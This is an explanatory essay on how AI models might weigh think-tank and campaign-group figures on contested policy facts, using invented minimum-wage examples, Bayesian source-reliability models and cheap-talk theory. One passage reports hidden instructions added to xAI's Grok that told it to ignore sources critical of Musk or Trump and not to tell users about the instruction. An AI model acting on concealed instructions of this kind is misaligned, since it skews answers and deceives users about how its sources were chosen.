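# How Language Models Should Weigh Advocacy Organizations as Sources on Contested Policy Facts

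## What an advocacy organization's figure is, and how it reaches an AI answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer factual questions about public policy, and many of the figures within their reach come from think tanks and campaign groups that want a particular policy adopted. An invented case shows the difficulty. A user asks how many jobs a proposed rise in the national minimum wage would cost. The assistant searches the web and finds two estimates. The Wage Floor Alliance, which campaigns for the rise, puts the loss at 100,000 jobs. The Open Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against it, puts the loss at 900,000. (Neither organization exists, and the numbers are made up.)

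The assistant could repeat whichever number it found first. It could give both without comment, or answer "between 100,000 and 900,000", which sounds like a range of expert opinion but is only two figures from interested parties. It could average the two, but the ordinary average is 500,000 while the geometric mean (three times the low figure, a third of the high one) is 300,000, and neither report supports either number. It could discount a figure because of who published it. Or it could read both reports to find out why they differ by a factor of nine.

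The reports may share most of their arithmetic. Suppose both start from 20 million low-paid workers whose pay would rise by 25 percent on average. If employers cut 0.02 percent of these jobs for every 1 percent increase in pay, they cut 0.5 percent in total, or 100,000 jobs. If they cut 0.18 percent for every 1 percent, the total is 4.5 percent, or 900,000 jobs. The reports then differ only in the ratio of job cuts to pay increases, which economists call an elasticity, and researchers can gather evidence about it.

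That is the factual part. Whether a raise for the 19.9 million people who keep their jobs is worth 100,000 lost jobs is a question about values, and people who agree on every number can still answer it differently. A contested policy fact, such as the job-loss estimate, is an empirical claim relevant to policy on which informed parties publish conflicting figures. The line between facts and values is not perfectly clean, because an analyst has to decide whether to count jobs or hours, whether a vacancy that an employer never fills is a lost job, and whether to stop counting after one year or ten. Campaigners have views about which of these matters. Once the analyst has stated these choices, though, the resulting number is a matter of evidence.

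### Think tanks and campaign groups

An advocacy organization publishes research or figures and also promotes particular policies. The term covers campaign groups and ideologically aligned think tanks, but not think tanks that do little campaigning. Weaver's *The Changing World of Think Tanks* (1989) describes three models: the "university without students", the contract researcher and the advocacy tank. *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* (2016) uses the same division and supplies the examples below. It was published by Brookings, itself a think tank, which it gives as an example of a "university without students".

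| Type | Main funders | Who sets the agenda | Usual product | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic in style | Foundations, corporations, individuals | Researchers and foundations | Monographs, journal articles | Brookings Institution, American Enterprise Institute, Hoover Institution |
| Contract research | Government agencies | The contracting agency | Reports for the client | RAND, Urban Institute |
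| Openly ideological | Foundations, corporations, individuals, trade unions | The organization's leaders | Short papers on current issues | Heritage Foundation and Heartland Institute (right); Center for American Progress and Economic Policy Institute (left) |

Few organizations fit one row neatly. The American Enterprise Institute sits in the academic row but is also a well-known conservative institution. Contract researchers have a reputation for objectivity, but their clients have interests. Brookings recounts that in 1995 the US Agency for International Development sponsored a study of its own programs in South Africa. One of the researchers' conclusions was that the programs deferred too often to the ruling party, and the agency refused to release the study until that conclusion was removed. Interest groups, meanwhile, now produce papers that look much like a think tank's. Furman University's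 *What's a Think Tank?* notes that the borders are so uncertain that nobody can say for sure how many think tanks the United States has. CEEP's *Ranking Think Tanks in Education Policy* (2025), from a research center at Indiana University, calls it "sometimes difficult if not impossible" to distinguish think tanks from other advocacy organizations. Scholars also disagree about how to label particular organizations. *Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn* argues in a footnote that "advocacy organization" fits the American Civil Liberties Union better than "think tank" does.

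An assistant can learn very little from the word "institute" in a publisher's name. It is more useful to know whether the publisher, or whoever paid for the work, is campaigning on the policy that the figure bears on, and whether the figure originated with the publisher. According to one definition that Brookings cites, advocacy tanks do no original research and put their own "spin" on existing work. That is too strong as a general rule, but when it is true, the figure has an earlier source that an assistant may be able to find.

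### Slant, error and two reasons for doubt

A reader might distrust the Open Enterprise Institute's figure of 900,000 lost jobs because its staff lack the skill to estimate job losses, or because they have a motive to publish a high number. A suspected motive suggests correcting the figure downward, but incompetence can cause errors in either direction, so a reader who suspects it can only give the figure less weight. If the Institute had reported a loss of only 100,000, which would be awkward for its own side, its motives would no longer be a reason to doubt the figure, though the reader could still doubt its competence.

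CEEP's brief ranks education-policy organizations separately on influence and expertise, and also looks at their politics. The American Enterprise Institute, on the right, and New America, on the left, score highly on both. The conservative Manhattan Institute ranks near the top for influence but well below that for expertise. Conservative and center-right organizations make up more than half of the most influential group. The expertise ranking is more mixed, though the brief adds that liberal-leaning groups often have more expertise. The rankings depend on CEEP's choice of measures and do not count errors in the organizations' figures, but they do show that an organization can hold a strong position and employ capable researchers.

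Slant is a source's tendency to report what suits its position, whether or not it is true. Reliability is how accurate its reports are on a given kind of question. A slanted organization can still publish accurate figures. The Open Enterprise Institute might commission ten sound studies and publish only the three that found large job losses in particular industries, without printing anything false. It might also publish a figure of 900,000 for bad reasons in a year when that figure happens to be correct. A university economist with no stake in the matter can still publish a wrong figure, for example by misplacing a decimal point.

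Research on media bias often measures slant alone. *A Measure of Media Bias* (Groseclose and Milyo, 2005) counted how often news outlets cited think tanks and policy groups, compared this with how often members of Congress cited the same groups, and gave each outlet an ideological score. Nearly every outlet scored to the left of the average member of Congress. Under this method, a newspaper that quoted only accurate figures from liberal groups would get the same score as one that quoted only false figures from the same groups.

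American tax officials have had to distinguish advocacy from distortion when deciding whether a charity counts as educational. A charity may advocate a position and still qualify if it gives a sufficiently full and fair account of the relevant facts. A federal appeals court found this regulation unconstitutionally vague in 1980. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 86-43* (1986) sets out the test that officials apply, which concerns an organization's method and not its viewpoint. It counts against an organization if a significant part of its output is unsupported opinion, if it distorts the facts it relies on, or if it uses inflammatory language more than objective evaluation. The test shows that a rule can permit advocacy and still penalize distortion, but it is coarse and meant for deciding tax status, and an organization that passes it may still publish a bad number.

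### From source to answer

Suppose the Open Enterprise Institute has published its figure of 900,000. Whether a user reads it depends on several things, most of which happen before the assistant starts writing.

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, which affects which claims it later treats as normal. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training sets of three openly documented models and used other language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Well over 90 percent were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by between 1.7 and 6.3 to one. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the stances the models expressed (r = 0.88). A correlation over eight issues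 does not prove that the data caused the models' stances, and the researchers did not check whether the documents were factually accurate.

A model's training data matters most when it answers from memory. *The attribution crisis in LLM search results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 14,000 real conversations with search-enabled models of an earlier generation. Google Gemini fetched no web pages in 34 percent of its responses, and OpenAI's GPT-4o fetched none in 24 percent.

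When the assistant does search, it fetches documents and puts them before the model, a step called retrieval. A page must be open to the assistant's crawler before it can be ranked. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports that 71 percent of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their content (FDD 2026), a figure it took from BuzzStream, a digital public relations firm. State-run media, which tend to be free, gain from this. *Revealed*, a report by the British think tank IPPR, found the BBC missing from the ChatGPT and Gemini answers it tested, and partly blamed unclear rules on access. If these think tanks are right, the pattern probably also helps advocacy organizations, which want people to read their papers and rarely charge for them.

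Ranking then reduces the number of pages that an answer draws on. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing in the summer of 2025. The AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, against 10.3 on a conventional results page. Of all the domains in the study, 37 percent appeared only in the AI engines' answers. When both kinds of engine returned the same site, it was most often the one that Google or Bing ranked first. The pages that AI engines cited were also easier to read, which would favor a four-page policy brief over a journal article, although the researchers did not look at think tanks separately.

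The model must now choose among a handful of pages. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the name on a page affects the choice. The researchers gave twelve models sets of three news stories, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, covering 3,855 events. They then swapped the outlets' names among the stories. The swap noticeably changed which stories the models picked, and most models, especially the larger ones, tended to pick whichever story carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Instructing the models not to favor any source had little effect. These results show source preference, which is a model's tendency to favor information because of the name attached to it, with the content held fixed.

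*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in live searches for products, hotels and scholarly papers. The study looked at pairs of items where one met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the model picked only one. When the worse item came from a site the model tended to prefer and the better one from a site it tended to avoid, the typical model picked the worse item 68 percent of the time. With the sites reversed, it did so 2 percent of the time. Nobody has shown that these numbers hold for policy questions, but one of the paper's explanations would carry over. Models relied more on the source when information about the item was missing, and a search snippet reading "900,000 jobs at risk" leaves out nearly everything a reader would need to judge it.

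The last step is how the assistant words the figure. "The rise would cost 900,000 jobs" and "the Open Enterprise Institute, which opposes the rise, estimates that it would cost 900,000 jobs" contain the same number but invite different levels of belief. The second uses attribution, meaning it tells the reader in the text who produced the figure. An assistant may not even link to a page that shaped its answer. Strauss and colleagues found that Perplexity's Sonar model visited about ten relevant pages per query and cited three or four.

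Developers sometimes tell a model explicitly how to weigh sources. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, someone at Elon Musk's company xAI added a line to the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok, telling it to ignore sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Users found the line because xAI makes those instructions public, and the company removed it. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July 2025, a new instruction told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". At least one user then reported an answer that criticized Democrats and cited the Heritage Foundation. Musk had complained about Grok's earlier use of Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group. A later version of the instruction, quoted in BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses*, ended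 with "No need to repeat this to the user."

Users could read those lines and argue about them, but they cannot do that when the weighting comes from the mix of documents in a training set, a newspaper's decision to block crawlers, or a model's tendency to pick familiar names. Counting citations does not show where the weighting came from. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that right-leaning outlets made up 0.3 to 1.2 percent of the news sources that OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models cited, and left-leaning outlets 14.5 to 26.3 percent. Paywalls, search rankings, the models' own preferences and real differences in quality could each have produced some of that gap.

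### Three policies

A developer who wants to choose the weighting rather than inherit it has three main options. Discounting means giving a report less weight, or correcting its figure, because of who issued it. Balancing means presenting the figures of opposed organizations side by side without judging which is right. Verification means tracing a figure to its data and method and checking whether they support it.

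Discounting makes sense only if an organization's ideology predicts errors in its figures, which studies of think-tank quality can test. The model must also be able to tell which sources to discount. Balancing avoids judging either organization, but the assistant still has to choose which two to set against each other, and 100,000 and 900,000 may both be wrong. Verification depends on whether the Wage Floor Alliance and the Open Enterprise Institute have published enough of their work to be checked, and whether the assistant can check it well in the time a user will wait. Whichever policy the developer picks, the assistant still has to tell the user something about where the number came from, and it is not obvious how much.

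## How far a report should move belief when the source's reliability is unknown

How much a report should change an assistant's belief in a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The assistant multiplies its starting odds that the claim is true by this ratio to get its new odds. If the Open Enterprise Institute would announce heavy job losses whether or not they were coming, its announcement has a ratio of 1 and should not change the assistant's odds. If the institute is five times as likely to announce them when they are coming as when they are not, an assistant that started at even odds should move to five to one, a probability of 0.83.

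The ratio depends on how reliable the Institute is, which the reader usually does not know. Several formal models of this situation show what a reader has to assume in place of that knowledge. They also show that one very natural way of deciding whom to trust works badly.

### A source that may or may not be reliable

Bovens and Hartmann's model of scientific instruments in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* applies equally well to a witness or a think tank. The reader assigns a probability r that the source is reliable. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one asserts the claim with probability a, whether or not the claim is true.

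Take the claim that the minimum-wage rise would cost more than 500,000 jobs. If the claim is true, a source can come to assert it in two ways: it is reliable (probability r), or it is unreliable and asserts the claim anyway (probability a(1−r)). If the claim is false, only the unreliable route is left. Dividing one total by the other gives

likelihood ratio = (r + a(1−r)) / (a(1−r))

The parameter *a* can represent slant, because an unreliable source can lean toward one answer. An unreliable opponent of the rise would nearly always predict heavy job losses, so *a* is high, say 0.9. An unreliable supporter would rarely predict them, so *a* is low, say 0.1, and a prediction of heavy losses from a supporter is a report against interest. The table compares the two cases for a reader who starts at 0.50 on the claim and 0.50 on the reliability of each source.

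| Who predicts a loss of more than 500,000 jobs | a | Likelihood ratio | New belief in the claim | New trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Enterprise Institute (opposes the rise) | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| A source with no slant | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Wage Floor Alliance (supports the rise) | 0.1 | 11 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

For the opposite claim, that the rise would cost fewer than 500,000 jobs, the Institute and the Alliance would trade places.

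The last column applies the same reasoning to the source. If h is the reader's starting probability for the claim, the probability that the source is reliable becomes hr / (hr + a(1−r)). This is higher than r only when h is greater than a, meaning that the claim is more likely to be true than an unreliable source would be to assert it. A report that suits the source's position can therefore make the claim more believable and the source less so. The reader learns a little about jobs from the Institute's report, but also has reason to trust the Institute less, because an unreliable opponent of the rise would almost always make the same claim.

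Usually the Institute makes the claim and the Alliance denies it. The denial suits the Alliance, so it also has a ratio of 2.1, in the other direction, and the reader's belief in the claim returns to 0.50. But the two organizations cannot both be right, so the chance that the Institute is reliable falls to 0.26, and so does the chance that the Alliance is. The chance that neither is reliable is 0.47.

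These results depend heavily on r. If the reader thinks the Institute is 90 percent likely to be reliable, a claim that suits its views has a ratio of 11, compared with 3 for an unslanted source at r = 0.5. An organization with strong views can therefore deserve more weight than a neutral one that is less likely to be reliable. At r = 0.1, the Institute's ratio is only 1.1. The ratio never falls below 1, so in this model a slanted report may be almost no evidence for the claim, but never evidence against it.

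Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) acknowledge in *Formal models of source reliability* that real sources rarely answer at random, but they defend the assumption that they do as a minimal picture a reader can form of an unfamiliar source. The model also fixes the value of *a* in advance, so it leaves out strategic speakers, such as an advocacy organization that might concede a small point to gain trust.

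### An organization's word and the evidence it passes on

So far the only evidence for the claim has been that a source asserted it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) calls this the testimonial aspect of source reliability and distinguishes it from the transmission aspect, in which the source passes on evidence from elsewhere. The paper's example is a doctor who bases a diagnosis on a laboratory's test report. If the Institute reports that restaurant employment fell in a certain city after an earlier wage rise, it is transmitting a finding that bears on the national question no matter who reports it.

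Bovens and Hartmann handle this by treating the city finding as a step between the national claim and the report. Let p be the probability of such a finding if the national claim is true, and q the probability if it is false. The likelihood ratio becomes (rp + a(1−r)) / (rq + a(1−r)). If p is 0.4 and q is 0.1, with r = 0.5 and a = 0.9 as before, the Institute's report has a ratio of 1.3. If someone confirms the finding in the city's employment records, the Institute's reliability no longer matters and the ratio rises to p/q, which is 4. That is the maximum, because one city is only moderate evidence about a country.

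Confirming the finding does not show how the Institute chose that city. Suppose it examined ten cities and would have reported any one that showed a fall. If the cities are independent, the chance of finding at least one fall is 0.99 if the national claim is true and 0.65 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.5, even though the finding is accurate.

A second supporting finding from the same source can reduce belief in the claim. With the numbers above, and assuming the Institute did not search through cities, its first report raises a reader's belief in the national claim from 0.50 to about 0.57. If it then reports a similar fall in a second city, that belief drops to 0.54. Such falls are fairly uncommon even if the national claim is true, so two reports in a row suggest that the Institute would report a fall whether or not one occurred. Bovens and Hartmann show that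 this happens when the source is probably unreliable, an unreliable source would probably give a positive report, and each finding is improbable in itself. A long list of supporting examples from a campaign group may meet these conditions.

### Correcting a number

Most contested policy facts are quantities, and for these it is more convenient to treat a published figure as the sum of the truth, ideological slant and random error. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) describe news reports this way in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*.

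Take the two invented estimates, 100 from the Alliance and 900 from the Institute, in thousands of jobs. Suppose that a reader thinks the Alliance's estimates tend to come out 100 too low and the Institute's 300 too high. Removing these slants turns 100 into 200 and 900 into 600. Suppose also that the noise has a standard deviation of 100 for the Alliance and 200 for the Institute. The most accurate weighted average gives each figure a weight proportional to one over the square of its standard deviation, so the Alliance's figure gets four times the weight of the Institute's:

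(4 × 200 + 1 × 600) / 5 = 280

The plain midpoint of the published figures is 500.

The organizations supplied only the 100 and the 900. The reader assumed both slants and both standard deviations, and assumed that the errors are independent and that there is no other evidence to include. Swapping the standard deviations would change the estimate from 280 to 520, and making them equal would change it to 400. Someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing the inputs, and the arithmetic would still look rigorous. If an assistant replaces the organizations' figures, which a user can trace, with 280 and doesn't state its assumptions, nobody can trace the new figure.

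The calculation also assumes that the reader knows each slant exactly, which no reader could justify. If the error in each assumed slant has a standard deviation of 150, the weights move closer together, the estimate rises to 337, and its standard deviation grows from 89 to 146. Uncertainty about a slant does more harm than its size, because a reader who knew the slant exactly could subtract it. Gentzkow and colleagues point to earlier work by Sethi and Yildiz on a related trade-off between well-informed sources, whose signals are precise, and well-understood sources, whose perspectives are familiar.

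The right correction also depends on the form of the slant. If the true figure is 600 job losses, the Institute will report 900 whether it adds 300 to every estimate or multiplies every estimate by 1.5. But if it later estimates that a smaller rise would eliminate 300 jobs, subtracting 300 leaves no job losses, while dividing by 1.5 leaves 200. A reader who has seen only the first report cannot tell which correction to apply.

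Organizations often publish a margin of error with an estimate, but a reader can doubt that too. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, analyze someone who is told how a signal was generated but does not fully trust the description. This person can still use Bayes' rule by assigning some probability to the description and the rest to an alternative, then revising those probabilities when the signal arrives. For the Institute's estimate, this would mean allowing for some chance that its model is much less accurate than its margin of error implies.

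### Ten reports from one camp

An assistant that searches for job-loss estimates may find ten papers by groups opposed to the rise. If all ten use the same elasticity or the same consultant's model, a mistake there will affect every one of them. Suppose each estimate contains an error that the whole camp shares, with standard deviation τ, and a separate error of its own, with standard deviation σ. When the reader averages n estimates, the separate errors partly cancel. The shared error is the same in every estimate, so it survives in full. The variance of the average (the square of its standard deviation) is

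τ² + σ²/n

With τ = 200 and σ = 100, again in thousands of jobs, a single estimate has a standard deviation of 224. Averaging ten estimates from the same camp reduces it only to 202, and no number of papers from that camp will bring it below 200. Averaging one paper from each of two camps reduces it to 158, provided that the camps' errors are independent, which they will not be if both rely on the same faulty survey. The formula covers only the unpredictable part of each camp's error, so the reader still has to correct for any known slant.

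For a yes-or-no claim, Bovens and Hartmann's model leads to much the same conclusion. If the Institute makes its congenial claim twice, the likelihood ratio rises only from 2.1 to 2.2, whereas two independent organizations with the same r and a would have a combined ratio of 4.5. Even that small gain from repetition assumes that an unreliable source decides anew each time what to say, and campaign groups tend to repeat the same message. A press release that repeats last month's paper adds no evidence. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) formalize this principle in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. Under their standard, belief should depend on the distinct observations behind a set of reports, however often people relay them, and they trained two small language models to follow it more closely.

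Two independent sources do not always support a claim more strongly than two reports from one source. Bovens and Hartmann find that a second source is better only if 1 − 2(1−a)(1−r) is greater than zero, where r is the probability that a source is reliable and a is the probability that an unreliable source makes the claim. With r = 0.3 and a = 0.1, the likelihood ratio is about 44 for two reports from one source and about 28 for one report from each of two sources. An unreliable source would seldom make such a claim even once, so a source that makes it twice is probably reliable. This could matter for an organization that keeps publishing findings against its own interest, if each finding comes from new work.

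Sources can also depend on one another through a shared background. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, give the example of three economists who each predict a crash and turn out to work for the same company. For an unlikely claim, Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts that trust in a source will first fall and then recover as others agree. Suppose the claim has a prior probability of 0.3, the source has a 0.5 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source would affirm the claim half the time. Trust in the first source drops from 0.5 to 0.38 after its own report, then rises to 0.53 and 0.61 as a second and third independent source agree. Participants in the experiments showed the same pattern. They also lowered their trust again on learning that the sources had, for example, all attended the same poor school.

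### Learning whom to trust

The calculations above need a starting value for r or for the slant. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) describes two ways to learn it. Outcome-based learning compares a source's past reports with what turned out to be true, as doctors can do to establish the accuracy of a pregnancy test. Belief-based learning compares the reports with what the reader already believes. Someone who hears a stranger say that the Earth is flat may come to believe it very slightly more and trust the stranger rather less.

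Outcome-based learning is much the safer of the two, but it requires outcomes that can be observed. A forecast of next year's budget deficit can be checked against the actual deficit, but an estimate of the jobs lost to a minimum-wage rise can't be checked directly, because nobody can observe how many jobs there would have been without the rise.

An organization's track record also needs to include cases where the truth was inconvenient for it. Bovens and Hartmann describe calibrating an archaeological dating technique on artifacts that have their dates chiseled into them. A reader could similarly test an advocacy organization by looking up two of its earlier claims that later proved true. If both claims suited the organization (a = 0.9), trust rises only from 0.50 to 0.55, because an unreliable source would probably have made them too. If both were awkward for it (a = 0.1), trust rises to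 0.99.

Without outcomes, the reader is left with belief-based learning. Bovens and Hartmann's model is one version of it, and the philosopher Erik Olsson developed another. In Olsson's model, reliability is the probability x that a source reports the truth. At 1 the source is always right, at 0.5 it might as well toss a coin, and at 0 it is always wrong, so that a reader who knew this could simply believe the opposite. The reader does not know x and spreads belief over all its possible values, with an average of m. When the source asserts a claim that the reader gives probability h, the new probability is

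mh / (mh + (1−m)(1−h))

which amounts to a likelihood ratio of m/(1−m). The reader then revises the spread over x. Each value gains or loses weight in proportion to xh + (1−x)(1−h), the probability that a source with that reliability would have made the claim. Trust rises if the reader already thought the claim more likely true than false, and falls if the reader thought the opposite.

Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability of 0.10 and has an average trust of 0.67 in its source, with the weight on each possible level of reliability rising in a straight line from zero. After the source makes the claim once, belief rises to 0.18 and trust falls to 0.55. After the source repeats it, belief rises to 0.21 and trust falls to 0.47. Because trust is now below one half, the reader counts a third report as evidence against the claim, and belief drops to 0.19. A reader who began with the same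 trust but thought the claim 90 percent likely would have raised trust to 0.74 after the first report, although neither reader has learned whether the claim is true.

Without prompting, people seem to judge a source's reliability partly by whether its earlier claims were expected. In one of Collins and colleagues' experiments, 416 participants read about a person, such as a nurse, who had made an expected claim, an unexpected claim, or no earlier claim. They then rated an unrelated claim by the same person from 0 to 10. Ratings were about 0.6 points higher after an expected claim than after an unexpected one, though nobody had told the participants that the unexpected claims were false.

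### How well belief-based trust works

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested Olsson's model in simulations where they knew the right answer. In each run, a simulated agent received ten reports from one source on whether a claim was true. The source's chance of reporting the truth and the share of claims that were true each ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with 1,000 runs for each combination. The agents began with a belief of 0.5 in the claim and an average trust of two thirds in the source. The researchers scored each agent by the squared difference between its final belief and the truth. They also ran a fixed-trust agent, which kept its trust at 0.66, and an optimal agent, which knew the source's true reliability. Merdes and colleagues later added an agent that used Bovens and Hartmann's model one report at a time.

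Surprisingly, both kinds of trust-updating agent were only about as accurate as the fixed-trust agent, and Olsson's agent did slightly worse when the source was highly reliable. None of the agents could detect a systematic liar, even though Olsson's model can represent one.

When an agent with Olsson's starting trust and an even prior hears the same claim three times, its belief rises to 0.67, 0.80 and then 0.90, and its trust rises to 0.75. These numbers are the same whether the source always tells the truth or always lies, because both kinds of source are consistent. Starting with less trust does not help, since an agent that starts at exactly 0.5 gives every report a likelihood ratio of 1 and learns nothing.

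Part of the trouble is that these agents process reports one at a time. After the first report, belief in the claim and trust in the source are no longer independent, but the agent still treats them as if they were. It reaches 0.90 after three reports, while an agent that considered all three together would reach only 0.80. Processing reports one at a time also makes the final belief depend on the order of the reports, which is hard to defend for an assistant that happens to open one search result before another. But Merdes and colleagues find that the correct calculation has a different problem. The initial trust continues to affect belief however many reports come in, so the reader has not really learned how far to trust the source.

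Background knowledge helps somewhat. When the researchers told the agents how often claims of this kind were true, Olsson's agent estimated the source's reliability much better, at least where such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false. But at those extremes it relied so heavily on its prior belief that it almost ignored the reports. It also did noticeably better than the fixed-trust agent against sources that were wrong more often than right, though its errors with these sources often stayed large.

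Von Sydow and colleagues then let 50 agents exchange views over 50 rounds, with sources that were right 66 percent of the time. The agents that both communicated and revised their trust got closest to the truth at first. They later fell behind agents that communicated but kept their trust fixed, because some groups split into camps that each treated the other's reports as evidence for their own side. These splits occurred even though no agent had a motive to reject the truth. The results depend on the chosen settings, and the researchers say they did not fully agree on how to interpret them.

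Gentzkow and colleagues show how a small bias can grow in a similar way. In their model, a person judges sources by how well their reports correlate with the person's own reasoning, which the person wrongly believes to be unbiased. Suppose this reasoning has a correlation of 0.2 with the truth and 0.1 with one side's ideology. In the simplest case, where the person cannot tell which answer suits which side, a source's perceived accuracy is its true accuracy plus half (0.1 divided by 0.2) of its ideological bias. A neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 has a perceived accuracy of 0.6. A friendly source with an accuracy of 0.4 and a bias of 0.6 has a perceived accuracy of 0.7, while an opposing source with the same accuracy and the opposite bias has a perceived accuracy of 0.1. The person therefore trusts the friendly source more than the more accurate neutral one, and gives almost no credence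 to the opposing source, even though it is as accurate as the friendly one. Seeing a wide range of sources does not necessarily help, because the person judges them all with the same biased reasoning.

An assistant could easily judge sources by whether they agree with it, for example by distrusting the Heritage Foundation or the Economic Policy Institute because their figures conflict with what it absorbed in training. The partisan documents that Ceron and colleagues found in training data leaned left, so what the assistant absorbed may well be biased, although nobody has measured how much this affects its judgments about particular organizations. Agreement is informative when the assistant has good independent grounds for its own estimate, such as official data it has examined. It often has no such grounds on a contested policy fact, so a figure that looks wrong to it may reflect a problem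 with its training as much as a problem with the organization.

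## The case for discounting figures from organizations with a stake

An advocacy organization chooses which questions to study and which results to publish, so its figures are a selected sample of the ones it could have published, and they can mislead even if each is accurate. This is a better argument for discounting them than the claim, often made by people who distrust advocacy organizations, that these organizations lie.

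Suppose the true job loss from the minimum-wage rise is 300,000, and the Open Enterprise Institute commissions ten honest studies of it. Each estimate has a random, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 100,000. If the Institute publishes only the three highest estimates, they will average about 407,000. If the Wage Floor Alliance also commissions ten studies and publishes only the three lowest, they will average about 193,000. Someone who checks the data and arithmetic in all six papers will find nothing wrong, because the bias comes from leaving the other fourteen studies unpublished. If a bigger research budget gave the Institute twenty studies to choose from, its top three would average even higher, at about 447,000.

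An organization can slant evidence by choosing which questions to study, just as it can by choosing which results to report. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) models an adviser who has to pay for information and decides what to investigate. She reports everything she learns, roughly because she has no reason to pay for information she means to hide. Her interests still affect her advice because they influence what she investigates.

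Discounting may also lead organizations to study more useful questions. In a model by Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert can learn about what suits him or what suits his client. If the client lets him make the decision, he learns only about what suits him. If he has to persuade the client, the client discounts advice based on that information, and in some situations this leads the expert to gather information that is equally useful to both. An assistant that repeats the Institute's figure at face value comes close to letting the Institute decide, and gives the Institute little reason to study what users want to know.

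### How much an interested expert can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that when an expert with a known stake can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it, the expert can convey only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Jiang (2025) works through the simplest case in *Module 4*, lecture slides from Duke University. The truth, m, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The listener wants to choose a number y as close as possible to m, while the expert wants y to be as close as possible to m + b. The bias b measures how far their interests differ.

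If 1 stands for a million lost jobs and b is 0.05, the Institute would like the public to act as if the loss were 50,000 jobs higher than it is. If readers took its figures literally, it would add 50,000 to each one. Readers who expected this would subtract 50,000, so the Institute would add 100,000, and so on. The Institute therefore cannot credibly report exact figures, but it can still credibly report rough ones.

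When the Institute indicates a range, readers choose the midpoint. A boundary between two ranges holds only if an expert who sees the truth lying exactly on it doesn't care which range to report. The expert's preferred number, which is the boundary plus b, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the boundaries, this condition gives

aᵢ₊₁ = 2aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁ + 4b

so each range is longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2 in this case. Three ranges with lengths x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4 fill the scale when x is 0.133. A fourth would not fit, since the lengths would come to at least 1.2. The Institute can therefore convey only that the loss is between 0 and 133,000, between 133,000 and 467,000, or between 467,000 and a million. Its announcement of 900,000 means "more than 467,000", and the reader's best estimate is 733,000.

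The lowest range is the narrowest because an organization that wants a high number has no reason to falsely report a low one. A report that goes against an organization's own interest is valuable for the same reason.

The table shows the effect of increasing the bias. The last column gives the share of the reader's original uncertainty, measured as variance, that remains after the report.

| Bias (b) | Ranges the expert can convey | Boundaries between them | Uncertainty remaining |
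|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

At a bias of 0.25, the upper of two ranges would have to be longer than the lower by 1, the length of the whole scale. That leaves no lower range, so the reader should keep an estimate of 500,000 whatever the Institute announces. At a bias of 0.05, the report still removes about four fifths of the uncertainty. The model therefore supports discounting a source's figures more as its stake grows, but not ignoring every source that has one.

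These are the best outcomes the model allows. It always has another in which readers ignore the expert and the expert, knowing this, says nothing useful. Crawford and Sobel concentrate on the most informative outcome because, before learning the truth, the expert prefers it too. An organization that readers distrust loses along with them. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof that such outcomes exist, and repaired it. The theorem itself is correct.)

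Real organizations can't always lie without consequence, since a false figure may embarrass them if someone finds the data. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts communication in which lying carries no penalty with an older line of theory in which speakers can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. A headline number that the Institute gives without supporting evidence resembles the first case. The Institute's decision to publish three studies and leave seven unpublished fits the second. A reader has reason to discount in both cases.

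### Reasoning backwards from a motive

Crawford and Sobel's listener knows exactly how far the expert's interests differ from her own. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, describe a listener who has to judge this. In their model, a speaker considers what the listener might do after hearing a statement. Each possible action has a value to the speaker of

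λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's own reward)

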